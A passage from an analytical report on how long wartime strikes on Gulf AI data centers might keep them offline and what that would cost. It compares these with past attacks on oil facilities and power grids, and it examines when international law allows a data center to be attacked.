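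Inspection causes part of the delay. Crews have to make the building safe, then test the power and cooling, then find out which machines survived the heat, smoke and water. AWS also planned to check the stored data carefully before bringing its zones back. Much of the repair work can happen at the same time, so the reopening date usually depends on the slowest task.

If the building is beyond repair, the best estimate of the outage is the time needed to build a new one. Song and colleagues put typical construction at 18 to 36 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate roughly two years in the UAE and the United States, plus another year for a 100-megawatt site to reach full capacity. A complete replacement would therefore take about three years.

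An owner who already has the land, permits, design and grid connection might rebuild faster. OpenAI had the first part of its Abilene site running in under a year and a half. But war slows rebuilding. It has disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, through which the UAE receives building materials, and may make it harder to attract the engineers who build power systems.

Large transformers can take as long to replace as the building. In North America the average wait is more than two years and can reach five, compared with one year before the pandemic, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Manufacturers make each one to order and are short of skilled workers. The International Energy Agency, as cited by Song and colleagues, found that average waits for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. Waits in the Gulf may be longer or shorter than in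 North America, but an owner without a spare could be unable to use an intact building full of working chips for two years.

The wait for replacement chips depends on how many the manufacturer can produce and whether other customers give up their place in the queue. Transport is easy because chips can be flown in, but a site in the UAE also needs American permission to import them. Under the reported limit in the 2025 deal, replacing every chip in Stargate UAE could use most of a year's imports, which the country had wanted for expansion.

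The replacements might also be a newer model. Nvidia now aims to release new chips every year, and its newer racks hold more chips and draw more power. A building designed for older racks could need different electrical equipment before it could run the new ones.

### What an outage costs

Using a financial model, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with new Nvidia GB200 chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A chip that rents for $10 an hour and is busy 70 percent of the time brings in about $5,100 a month, so $200 million corresponds to about 39,000 chips. At that rate, six months offline would lose the site about $1.2 billion in revenue.

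A 1-gigawatt site would lose ten times as much revenue, about $12 billion. This assumes that the whole site is offline, that its chips are new and that none of the work moves to the company's other chips. It also assumes that the price of computing stays the same when there is ten times as much to sell. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that most costs grow in proportion to a site's size, but revenue may not.

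This estimate is probably high. At almost $2 billion a month, Stargate UAE would take in $30 billion, its reported cost, in about 15 months. Few investments do that, so either the assumed rent is too high or the $30 billion leaves out some of the equipment. The $10 rent is based on on-demand prices for chips, and large customers with long contracts usually pay less. If they paid half as much, the loss would be half as large.

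The age of a site's chips affects the loss even more. Rents fall as better chips come out, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect that a 100-megawatt site's monthly revenue could drop into the tens of millions of dollars before it replaces its chips. At $50 million a month, six months offline would cost $300 million, a quarter of what the same outage would cost when the site was new. The electricity saved would offset little of the loss in either case, since electricity generally costs less than 10 percent of an American site's revenue.

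An outage is also much more expensive than a delay in opening. In the same model, a six-month delay reduces the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt American site by only $353 million. The owner of a delayed site usually has not yet received the chips and will sell their computing time later. An outage idles chips that the owner has already paid for, and they lose value while unused.

All of this assumes that the chips survive. Epoch AI estimates that IT equipment, mostly the chips and their servers, makes up about 70 percent of the cost of building an AI data center, while Bank of America puts the share at about 80 percent. If the $30 billion for Stargate UAE splits the same way, the equipment accounts for $21 billion to $24 billion, and the building, power and cooling for $6 billion to $9 billion. With the chips intact, six months of lost revenue would exceed the cost of rebuilding everything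 else, so the owner should be willing to pay a great deal for faster repairs.

If the chips are destroyed, the owner has to spend another $21 billion or more to replace them and wait for delivery, on top of any repairs to the building. If the chips were old, the value lost is less than the cost of replacing them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners replace chips every four years, so a chip destroyed after three years would have had only its least profitable year left.

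Rent also leaves out part of the loss to a company that trains its own models. Its competitors would keep training while its site was closed, and their better models could win customers who would not come back when it reopened.

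## What do past attacks on oil facilities and power grids show?

Three damaged data centers are too few to show what such attacks usually achieve. States have attacked oil facilities and power grids far more often, and there is a long record of how much damage those campaigns did, how long recovery took and what the attackers gained.

### The tanker war, 1984–1988

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. Within three months Iran had wrecked Iraq's two oil terminals at the head of the Gulf, and Iraq had to export by pipeline instead. Iran still shipped most of its oil from one place, Kharg Island, and in 1984 Iraq began a sustained campaign against the tankers that loaded there. Iraq wanted to cut off the oil revenue that paid for Iran's war. It also hoped Iran would retaliate against neutral ships, so that outside powers would step in and press for an end to the war.

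Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, counted 546 merchant ships damaged and about 430 civilian sailors killed over the whole conflict. Large tankers proved hard to sink because crude oil does not ignite easily and the many separate tanks inside the hull keep the ship afloat. The Strauss Center at the University of Texas counted 239 oil tankers hit, of which 55 (23%) were total losses.

In August 1985 Iraq turned to heavy raids on Kharg itself. Iran began ferrying oil to Sirri Island, farther down the Gulf, where customers could load more safely. When Iraqi aircraft reached Sirri a year later, Iran moved the loading again, to Larak in the Strait of Hormuz. It also lowered its prices to offset the cost of buyers' insurance. Exports dipped after the worst raids but never stopped.

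The oil market hardly reacted to the attacks. The average price fell from about $28 a barrel in 1985 to about $14 in 1986, during some of the heaviest of them, because Saudi Arabia had raised its output to win back customers. That fall probably cost Iran more than the Iraqi bombs did.

Iraq had more success with its second aim. Iran could not attack Iraqi tankers, since Iraq exported its oil by pipeline, so it attacked ships trading with Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which were lending Iraq money. Kuwait asked for protection, and in July 1987 the U.S. Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag. By April 1988 the Navy was sinking Iranian warships. Iran accepted a ceasefire that July, though it had also just lost a series of battles on land.

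### Abqaiq and Khurais, 2019

The Abqaiq plant in eastern Saudi Arabia, run by the state oil company Aramco, is the world's largest facility for removing gas from crude oil to make the oil safe to ship. On September 14, 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Abqaiq and the Khurais oil field. Saudi output fell by 5.7 million barrels a day, more than half of the country's production and over 5 percent of the world's.

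The Houthis claimed the attack, but UN experts later concluded that the group had not launched it. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it. If Iran was responsible, it was probably trying to show that American sanctions on its oil could seriously hurt other exporters too.

Aramco later told investors that production had returned to its earlier level by September 25, eleven days after the attack. Even if none of the lost production had been restored before then, the total loss would have been about 63 million barrels. Saudi Arabia had roughly 180 million barrels of crude in storage, so it could keep its customers supplied, although some had to accept a different grade.

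Aramco repaired the plant quickly in large part because the weapons damaged only five of its 18 stabilization columns, the tall vessels that remove gas from the crude. The company could run the others harder while it fixed those five. It also had spare parts and thousands of workers close by. Most importantly, nobody attacked the plant again during the repairs.

Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, rose by nearly 15 percent on the first day of trading after the attack. Saudi Arabia had most of the world's spare production capacity, and traders did not yet know how much of it they could still count on. By early October the price had fallen below its level before the attack.

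President Trump responded with sanctions and extra troops but did not strike Iran. That autumn, Saudi Arabia opened quiet talks with the Houthis. The attack may have been one reason, and another was that Saudi Arabia had spent four years fighting an expensive war in Yemen that it was not winning.

### Gulf energy sites, 2026

The attacks of 2026 did much more lasting damage. Early in the war, Israel struck oil depots in and around Tehran, and Iran sent drones against refineries in neighboring states that host American forces. Israel then attacked South Pars, the Iranian part of a gas field shared with Qatar, and Iran immediately hit the Qatari side. These gas field attacks raised the price of Brent by more than 6 percent, according to *Targeting Enemy Logistics*, a Just Security article by a teacher at the U.S. Military Academy. The article argues that Iran was trying to cause political and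 economic harm, and sees little sign that the Gulf sites Iran struck were supplying anyone's armed forces.

The worst damage was at Ras Laffan, the industrial city where Qatar liquefies natural gas for export. On March 19, Iranian strikes knocked out two of the 14 production lines for liquefied natural gas (LNG), known as trains. The two trains had a capacity of 12.8 million tonnes a year, about 17 percent of the total. The strikes also disabled a plant that converts gas into liquid fuels, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Ras Laffan LNG* (2026).

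Repair times at this one site vary widely. On December 5, almost nine months after the attack, Qatar's energy minister, Saad Sherida al-Kaabi, said that mechanical repairs to the gas-to-liquids unit were complete and that it should restart within weeks. Varghese (2026) reports in *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27* that he expected the two LNG trains back between the middle and the end of 2029. That is more than three years after the attack, at the short end of an earlier estimate of three to five years.

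Physical damage explains only a small part of the fall in Qatar's LNG exports. From April to September, exports were almost 90 percent lower than a year earlier, though 83 percent of capacity was intact. The main obstacle was that ships could no longer safely use the Strait of Hormuz. A person familiar with the plant said in June that the undamaged units could reach full output within a month, according to Reuters' *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026). But by late September, deliveries had recovered to only about a third of their prewar level. Qatar was sending older tankers through the strait and transferring their cargo to ships waiting outside, at about ten times the normal freight rate. Strategic Energy Map cites a Bloomberg estimate that the disruption was costing Qatar roughly $1 billion a week.

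The International Energy Forum, an organization of energy-producing and energy-consuming countries, warned that the world had little spare LNG capacity to cushion the loss (Gnana, 2026, *Qatar LNG won't return to normal when Hormuz reopens, executives say*). In 2019, Saudi Arabia could replace lost output from Abqaiq with oil from its storage tanks. But LNG is much harder to store in large amounts because it slowly boils off, and few other plants can make more of it at short notice.

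The damage has not settled the war either. A ceasefire came less than three weeks after the Ras Laffan strikes, but the closure of the strait and the fighting itself were also pushing governments towards one, and the two sides were exchanging strikes again by June. Al-Kaabi's response was conciliatory, calling for a worldwide ban on attacking energy infrastructure and describing the Iranians as "our neighbours forever". Qatar had already been conciliatory towards Iran before the war, so his remarks are weak evidence that the attack changed its policy.

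### Iraq's grid, 1991

Electricity is harder to stockpile than oil, and damage to one part of a power grid can cause failures far away. Generators have to produce as much electricity as users draw at every moment. If a power station or large substation stops working, the frequency and voltage shift, and automatic switches disconnect other equipment to protect it. That puts more load on the equipment still running, so a few hits can black out a whole region even if most of its power stations are intact. Operators can usually restore power within hours or days after this kind of blackout, but destroyed transformers can take years to replace.

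The American-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait attacked the Iraqi grid from the first night of its air campaign, January 17, 1991. The immediate aim was to disrupt air defenses and military command, but some planners were also thinking about the period after the war. John Warden, an Air Force colonel who helped design the campaign, told *The Washington Post* that Saddam Hussein could not repair the grid without outside help, and that this gave the coalition long-term leverage. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin note in *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* that most histories of attacks on objects with both military and civilian users start with this campaign.

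According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study that the U.S. Air Force commissioned, Iraq lost the use of about 88 percent of its generating capacity. Operators had shut down part of that capacity themselves to protect it. The planners had wanted to hit only the switchyards and transformers outside the generator halls, so that Iraq could restore power fairly soon after the war. Many air units never received this guidance or ignored it, and bombed the generators as well.

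Crews got some stations running again within months by taking parts from others, but Iraq's generating capacity had not fully recovered by 2003. According to a UN and World Bank assessment that year, capacity was about 9,300 megawatts in 1990, about 2,300 after the 1991 war and about 4,500 just before the American invasion of 2003. Sanctions restricted imports of spare parts throughout the years between the wars.

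The harm to civilians came mostly through water. Without electricity, pumps lost pressure, treatment plants stopped, and raw sewage ran into the rivers people drank from. Cases of typhoid, cholera and severe diarrhea rose. Alberto Ascherio and colleagues surveyed households across Iraq in August and September 1991. In *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 1992, they estimated that about 46,900 more children under five had died between January and August 1991 than would have in normal times.

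The survey could not separate the effects of the blackout from those of sanctions and the uprisings that followed the war. Surveys conducted after 2003 found no large and lasting rise in child mortality during the 1990s, which casts doubt on much higher estimates for that decade. The exact toll is uncertain, but the link from lost power to dirty water and disease is well established.

Iraq's army left Kuwait after six weeks of bombing and a 100-hour ground offensive. The blackout probably made the army harder to command, but the coalition was also bombing its headquarters, radars and supply lines, and the army had its own generators. Warden's leverage did not remove Saddam Hussein, who was still in power twelve years later.

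### Serbia's grid, 1999

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on March 24, 1999, to make President Slobodan Milošević withdraw his forces from Kosovo. It first attacked the power grid more than five weeks later, on the night of May 2, by dropping canisters that released clouds of fine carbon fibers over switchyards. The fibers short-circuited the equipment and cut power to about 70 percent of Serbia, the larger part of Yugoslavia, but destroyed little. Crews cleaned the lines and restored most of the supply within about a day.

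NATO gave a military reason for the blackout. Its spokesman, Jamie Shea, said it would force the Yugoslav armed forces to choose between hospitals and their own computers when allocating the remaining power. But he also boasted that NATO now had its finger on Serbia's light switch, which sounds more like a message to Milošević and the public.

From May 22, NATO used explosive bombs on the same system. These broke transformers and power-station equipment, causing longer outages that stopped many of Belgrade's water pumps. Serbia restored most of its supply in the weeks after the war but was short of electricity the following winter. Milošević accepted NATO's terms on June 3, a month after the first blackout. Historians still disagree about how much the blackouts influenced his decision.

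### Ukraine's grid since 2022

Russia's campaign against the Ukrainian grid has lasted far longer than either of these. It began on October 10, 2022, eight months into the full-scale invasion. Strikes in the first winter mainly hit the high-voltage substations that connect the network. Hathaway and colleagues cite a study that identified 223 strikes on power infrastructure in seven months. After a wave of strikes on November 23, 2022, all of Ukraine's nuclear power stations disconnected from the grid, and half of Moldova, which shares power lines with Ukraine, lost electricity.

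In 2024 Russia shifted its attacks to Ukraine's power stations. Between March and August it destroyed about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of what Ukraine needs in winter, according to UN monitors cited in *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026). By June, 73 percent of the country's thermal generating units were out of operation, and some cities had no power for 12 hours or more a day in midsummer.

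The winter of 2025–26 was worse. According to Denys Shmyhal, a former prime minister, Russian attacks that winter damaged 1,613 energy sites and knocked out another 9 gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity (Черненко, 2026, *Из-за обстрелов России Украина потеряла 9 ГВт генерации*). By January, Ukraine had about 11 gigawatts available against peak winter demand of 18, according to UN figures (SocPortal, *UN confirms more than 15,000 civilian deaths in Ukraine since February 2022*). Available capacity fell below 10 gigawatts at some point in the season, according to a Kyiv School of Economics study (Aris, 2026, *Ukraine’s energy future hinges on reform as war damage tops $88bn*). Some blackouts lasted more than 48 hours. Heating failed in about half of Kyiv's apartment blocks as the temperature fell to minus 20°C.

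Estimates of how much generating capacity Ukraine has lost over the whole war vary widely. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Needs $91B to Fix Energy System Over Next 10 Years* estimates that by summer 2024 the country had lost nearly 27 of its 36 prewar gigawatts, but this includes power stations that Russia had captured, among them Europe's largest nuclear plant. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's *Strengthening Ukraine’s energy security* gives a similar loss of about 70 percent in the first two years. In May 2026 Ukrainian officials put the capacity lost to attacks at just 11.5 gigawatts, according to Citizen Digital's *Ukraine says Russian attacks have wiped out 11.5GW of power capacity*. Adding up each year's losses would overstate the total, because Russia has hit some stations again after Ukraine repaired them.

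Repairs have been fast by peacetime standards. Ukraine had restored about 3 gigawatts before the winter of 2025–26, according to the International Energy Agency. It lost 9 gigawatts that winter, and in June 2026 the energy ministry planned to restore 6.2 of them before the next heating season (Delo.ua's *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону*). Ukraine is also replacing large stations with many small ones, so each missile can destroy less. By July it had 1.8 gigawatts of small gas-fired generation running, according to Delo.ua's *1,8 ГВт уже працює*.

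Russia attacked again before winter. Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes on the energy sector between September and the third week of November, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026). One attack, on the night of October 13, significantly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. Maxim Timchenko, who runs DTEK, Ukraine's largest power company, said many stations hit that autumn would stay offline until at least the following summer, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (2026). He said one station faced dozens of drones, 25 cruise missiles and six or seven ballistic missiles in a single barrage.

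Saudi Arabia's oil facilities recovered after the 2019 attack, but Ukraine's power grid has not, because Russia has struck it repeatedly. Over four years, Russia attacked the national grid operator's substations more than 900 times and hit five of them more than 30 times each, according to DiXi Group's *Russian War Against Ukraine* (2026). Russia also killed 247 power workers on duty. New strikes have been damaging equipment before crews could finish the last repair, Mukhina reports in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter* (2026).

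Attacks on Ukraine's energy sector have caused financial losses greater than the value of the damaged equipment. Euromaidan Press' *Lights on, economy limping* (2026) puts direct damage to the sector at close to $25 billion. Aris cites a World Bank assessment that puts losses in energy and mining at $88.2 billion and the cost of recovery through 2035 at $90.6 billion.

### The six cases side by side

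| Case | Attacker's main aim | Damage | Recovery | Effect on the war or market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker war, 1984–1988 | Iraq: cut Iran's oil income and draw in outside powers. Iran: punish Iraq's backers | 546 merchant ships over the whole war | Iran kept exporting by moving its loading points | Oil prices fell; the U.S. Navy intervened against Iran |
| Abqaiq and Khurais, 2019 | Uncertain; probably to answer sanctions on Iran | 5.7 million barrels a day | Output back in 11 days | Brent up nearly 15 percent in a day, then down again within weeks |
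| Gulf energy sites, 2026 | Iran: raise the economic and political cost of the war | 17 percent of Qatar's LNG capacity, plus refineries and other plants | About 9 months for one unit at Ras Laffan, over 3 years for two others | Brent up more than 6 percent after the gas field attacks; war unresolved |
| Iraq, 1991 | Disrupt command; gain leverage after the war | About 88 percent of generating capacity | About half of prewar capacity 12 years later | Quick coalition victory, with the blackout's share unclear; severe harm to water and health |
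| Serbia, 1999 | Disrupt the army; press Milošević to settle | Power to about 70 percent of Serbia on the first night | About a day at first, weeks or more after later strikes | Settlement a month later, for disputed reasons |
| Ukraine, 2022 to the present | Weaken the economy, arms industry and public will | 9 gigawatts in the winter of 2025–26 alone | 6.2 gigawatts due back by autumn 2026; new damage will last into 2027 | Ukraine still fighting, at great economic cost |

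Recovery times range from a day to more than a decade, and the size of the attack does not explain the difference. The attack on Abqaiq cut off far more of the world's oil supply than Iraq's attacks on Iran ever did, yet the facility recovered in eleven days. Recovery was quick where the attacks stopped and the owner had spare equipment, but slow where attacks continued, as in Ukraine, or where the owner could not buy parts, as in Iraq. At Ras Laffan, a single attack caused a delay of years because LNG trains are huge, purpose-built machines.

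### Do such attacks achieve their aims?

The political scientist Robert Pape made the best-known case that hurting civilians almost never makes a government give in. His *Bombing to Win* (1996) examined air campaigns from the First World War to 1991 and found that those that took away a government's means of winning on the battlefield succeeded more often. Thomas Griffith, a U.S. Air Force officer, reached a similar conclusion about electricity in *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994), which covered bombing from the Second World War to Iraq. He found that blackouts had not turned people against their governments and had done little to armies, which use a small share of a country's electricity and have their own generators. He allowed that blackouts could slow arms production in a long war.

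Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power grid has tested these claims for four years. In October 2022, two weeks into the campaign, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 86 percent of Ukrainians wanted to keep fighting even if Russia went on shelling their cities. Global Rift and Euromaidan Press both conclude that Russia has failed to break Ukraine's will. After Russia struck a power station near Kyiv in April 2024, President Vladimir Putin said the purpose was to affect Ukraine's arms industry. Yet Ukraine's drone production rose from a few thousand in 2022 to well over a million in 2024. The blackouts did not stop production, though Ukraine might have made more drones with reliable electricity.

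Gallup found in 2022 that 73 percent of Ukrainians wanted to fight until victory. By July 2025 only 24 percent did, while 69 percent wanted a negotiated end as soon as possible. Cold and darkness may have contributed to this shift, and the casualties, the stalemate at the front and doubts about American support surely did, but no poll can separate these causes. Wanting negotiations also does not mean accepting Russia's terms, and the Ukrainian government had still not accepted them in late 2026.

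Serbia is the best case for those who think such attacks can work. Stephen Hosmer of the RAND Corporation argued in 2001 that Milošević settled largely because he expected NATO to destroy the rest of the country's infrastructure if he refused. On this view, the power cuts of May persuaded him because they showed what further attacks would do. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman, writing in *International Security* in 2000, thought it was a mistake to credit any single form of pressure. By June, Russia had stopped backing Milošević's position and NATO was openly discussing a ground invasion. NATO also demanded much less of Serbia than Russia has of Ukraine, since it wanted a province and not the end of the Serbian state.

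The strongest evidence of strictly military effects comes from attacks on fuel production. In 1944 American and British bombers attacked the German plants that made gasoline from coal. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September, and the German air force could no longer train pilots or fly much. The attacks worked because the German armed forces needed this fuel and had no other large source of it, and because the bombers returned whenever a plant reopened. Ukraine now seems to be attempting something similar. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in November 2026 that Ukrainian strikes had disabled more than half of Russia's refining capacity.

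The dispute is partly about what the attackers wanted. Oleksandr Danylyuk, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, told ABC News that Russia's objective is "cumulative economic damage and urban destabilization". If so, Russia is achieving the first aim, whether or not Ukrainians become more willing to surrender. Iran's attack on Ras Laffan succeeded in the same limited sense. Attackers have destroyed a great deal of wealth this way, but they have much less often won a political concession that can be traced to the destruction.

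Past attacks have also made new enemies for the attacker. Iran's attacks on Kuwaiti trade in the 1980s brought the U.S. Navy into the Gulf against it, as Iraq had hoped. An attack on an American company's cluster in the UAE could draw in the United States in the same way, but that risk would deter Iran much less if the United States were already in the war.

### How far the comparison with data centers holds

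Oil supplies recover from an attack largely because people can draw on stored oil, but computing time cannot be stored. If the full Stargate UAE cluster, with somewhat fewer than half a million chips, were offline for a day, its users would lose more than 10 million chip-hours, with no stored computing time to replace them. Remote backups save only the results of past computing, such as model weights and customers' records.

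AI computing also has little spare capacity. Saudi Arabia used to keep oil wells idle on purpose, partly for political influence, but AI companies probably have no such reserve because idle chips lose value so quickly. In this respect, AI computing in 2026 is more like LNG than crude oil. As a share of world supply in early 2026, losing the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would be a smaller loss than Abqaiq was, and losing the full gigawatt would be a larger one. That share shrinks every month as companies add clusters elsewhere. This growth partly makes up for the lack of spare capacity, since a company that loses a site can use chips it had meant for expansion.

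Computing, like oil, has a world market, but it is easier to reroute. In 2026, Qatar had intact LNG trains but no safe way to ship the gas. Inference can move to another country without any ship passing through the Strait of Hormuz, if a data center there has room. This flexibility also gives attackers less leverage. An oil shortage raises prices for drivers worldwide at once because they cannot easily use less. Many users of computing can wait a few weeks for a training run or use a smaller model, so losing a Gulf cluster would probably move the world price of computing much less than losing Abqaiq moved the price of oil.

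Data centers resemble power grids more closely in how failures cascade, but the match is imperfect. Failures spread between data centers through software and demand, as they did within Amazon's UAE region while sites in other regions kept running. Losing one data center does not trip others hundreds of miles away, the way a failing substation can. An AI company with clusters on several continents should therefore be able to contain the damage better than a national grid can, unless its systems all depend on something housed at the lost site.

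Attacks on the grid can also cut power to a data center. An attacker who wanted to shut down the cluster near Abu Dhabi could hit power stations or substations instead. On-site generators would help for a while, but grid attacks can cause shortages that last for years, as they have in Ukraine. Such an attack would also harm civilians far more than a strike on the data center, because the Gulf states get most of their drinking water from desalination plants, which need energy. The Iraqi deaths of 1991 resulted from the same dependence of water on power. A training cluster has no comparable link to public health, though a general cloud region may have a weaker one if hospitals rely on it and have no backup.

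Data centers, like power grids and LNG plants, rely on equipment that takes years to replace. Repairing the two Ras Laffan trains will take more than three years, about as long as rebuilding a data center from nothing. The gas that Qatar failed to sell is still underground, and the repaired trains will make the same product as before. But chips that sit idle for three years while their power supply is rebuilt will be close to worthless, and the lost computing time cannot be recovered.

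Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power grid is the most worrying precedent for an owner deciding whether to rebuild. Ukraine keeps repairing its substations under fire because people would freeze otherwise, and foreign governments help pay for the repairs. A company with a damaged cluster in the Gulf has no such duty to rebuild there. If it expects another attack before it can recover the cost of repairs, it will do better to install the new chips elsewhere. The attacker will then have closed the site permanently with far fewer weapons than Russia has used on a single Ukrainian power station.

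## When does a data center become a lawful military target?

An army may lawfully attack a data center only if the site is helping the enemy's military operations, or reliable evidence shows that it will, and only if disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. Every other data center is a civilian object, and deliberately attacking it is illegal no matter who owns it. Nearly all states accept this rule, but it is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely tell what a data center's computers are doing.

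### Which rules apply

The law of armed conflict binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. Whether a state had the right to go to war is a separate question under the UN Charter. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* argues that the United States and Israel broke the Charter by attacking Iran, yet it holds Iran to the same targeting rules as its enemies. Rules that depended on who started the war would soon collapse, because nearly every government at war claims to be defending itself.

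These rules covered Amazon's sites from the first strike, although the war had begun between other countries. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that fighting between two states is enough to create an armed conflict. Iran began one with the UAE and Bahrain when it fired on targets there that were not American bases.

The main written version of the targeting rules is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to it, but they are bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as legally binding. The difference hardly matters for the definition of a military objective. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* uses the treaty's wording, and the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the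 “War-Sustaining” Debate* says there is little question that the definition is customary law. Whether a state is bound by the treaty or only by customary law matters more when it claims to be retaliating.

### The test in Article 52(2)

Article 52(2) of the protocol sets a two-part test. An object must make an effective contribution to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either part is civilian.

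An object qualifies by nature if it is inherently military, like a warship or a command post. Schmitt's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, published in Just Security, argues that civilian infrastructure can never qualify this way. But the Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein thought oil was so vital to modern warfare that even crude oil fields were military by nature, according to Lieutenant Colonel Casey Biggerstaff's Just Security article on enemy logistics. Someone could argue the same about frontier compute. The consequences would be serious, because an object that is military by nature remains a target even when no army is using it.

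A site can qualify by its location if its position matters to the fighting, such as a bridge on a supply route or a hill that overlooks the enemy. Stargate UAE would probably not qualify just because it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, since destroying the cluster would not open or block a route.

Use means how an object is used now, and purpose means how someone intends to use it later. Most arguments about data centers concern one or the other. The *Expert Q&A* illustrates purpose with a civilian building that is being converted for an army by adding military communications and hardening it against attack. A company that hardens its own data center against drones does not give it a military purpose, though an enemy might claim it does.

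An object can make an effective contribution to military action without being used directly in combat. A warehouse of spare drone parts would qualify, for example. But the contribution has to be real and identifiable, and military action includes logistics and supply but not politics or the economy in general.

The requirement of a definite advantage is often the harder one to meet. The advantage need not be immediate, but it must be concrete and military. Financial loss, low morale and pressure to negotiate do not count. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission made this limit less clear when, ruling on Ethiopia's 2000 bombing of an Eritrean power station, it reasoned that effective pressure to end a war was a very evident military advantage. Schmitt objects that this makes the word "military" meaningless. By that reasoning, an army could bomb anything whose loss would put enough pressure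 on its enemy to end the war.

The law has no blanket exemption for data centers. Protocol I gives extra protection to certain objects, including drinking water supplies and nuclear power stations, but it does not mention data centers. SMEX, a digital rights group, says data centers should not count as lawful targets at all.

### Why a military contract is not enough

Amazon shares a Pentagon cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, with Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Klonowska and Schmitt write that such a contract alone does not make a data center a lawful target, because the building under attack must itself serve the military. Moffet and Travers count more than 900 Amazon data centers in over 50 countries in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, an article on the law blog Opinio Juris. If the contract were enough, an enemy of the United States could treat all of them as targets.

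Ukraine's attack on two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, raised the same issue in July 2026. President Zelenskyy said the warehouses supplied components for drones and navigation equipment. If true, that could make those two buildings lawful targets, but it would not change the legal status of the company's other warehouses. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* points out that the warehouses have only a shareholder in common, which is irrelevant to the test.

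The Revolutionary Guards' list of 18 technology companies therefore has no legal value as a list of targets. Iran's Tasnim news agency had published an earlier list on March 11 that at least named particular facilities as "enemy technology infrastructure", but Iran would still need evidence about each one.

Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept (2026) that an enemy may lawfully target a data center that works solely or primarily for the military. By this standard, some data centers are easy to classify, such as those in Des Moines, Iowa, and Northern Virginia that serve the two cloud regions Microsoft reserves for the Pentagon.

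Separate buildings on one site also need separate assessments. In Schmitt's example of a fuel depot where only some tanks hold military fuel, only those tanks are lawful targets. If an army used one building on the UAE-US AI Campus, the others would remain civilian. The next section covers buildings shared by military and civilian users.

### Applying the test to four sites

A data center is most clearly a lawful target when an army uses it to process intelligence, such as satellite images or intercepted calls, because the site then contributes to military operations and losing it would slow them down. Even then, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive.

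Such a site can be far from the fighting. Unit 8200, part of Israel's military intelligence, reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025. The building might well have met the test. But the Netherlands was not at war, so an attack would also have raised the question of whether the attacker had any right to use force on Dutch soil.

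A data center remains civilian if the only data the armed forces keep there is personnel records unrelated to military operations. Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of human resources files on park rangers who work for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps is part of the army, but losing the files would not affect any military operation. Losing records of which pilots are fit to fly could affect operations, so storing those records could make the data center a military target.

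A site that trained a military model but no longer runs it is also civilian, because destroying it would not affect copies running elsewhere and so would bring little military advantage. In a possible case described by The Intercept, Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips at an Amazon data center in Indiana, and the American military reportedly used Claude to speed up its airstrikes on Iran.

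The *Expert Q&A* applies the same principle to a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which a Tomahawk missile struck on the first day of the war. The building had belonged to the Revolutionary Guards many years earlier, but by the time of the strike it was plainly civilian.

But Kalpouzos added that the Indiana site could become a target if it were still training the model for military operations, for example to classify objects better. AI companies update their models every few months, often on the same clusters, so a training site could gain and lose its protection several times during a long war without any visible change to the building.

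The hardest case is a frontier training cluster that has no military user but might get one. Nearly any such cluster could switch to military work as soon as someone loads different software, whereas a car factory needs months to start making tanks. An attacker might argue that by the time it has proof of military use, it will be too late to act.

This argument fails legally. The evidence of planned military use has to be good enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that it will happen, and Schmitt says that mere capacity for conversion does not meet that standard. If it did, the number of lawful targets would be enormous. A contract can matter if it commits a particular building to military work. Moffet and Travers give the example of a facility whose operator has explicitly agreed to host future military AI. An order reserving part of the cluster for an air force would also be strong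 evidence, unlike a general statement that AI will be important in war.

Much of Stargate UAE is still under construction, so an attacker would have to justify striking those parts by their purpose, meaning their intended future use. The partners named when OpenAI announced the project are all companies. Unless Iran has evidence of a planned military user, it could not lawfully attack the cluster on the ground that the Emirati or American armed forces might one day want it.

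### What if the attacker is unsure?

Under what Klonowska and Schmitt call the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether an object is military must treat it as civilian. Under the Pentagon's manual, commanders should presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Commanders are seldom certain, however. Whether they may attack despite some doubt depends on the attack's value and chance of success, how uncertain the identification is, and how badly a mistake would harm civilians. An attacker would therefore need strong evidence before striking a cloud region that banks and clinics rely on.

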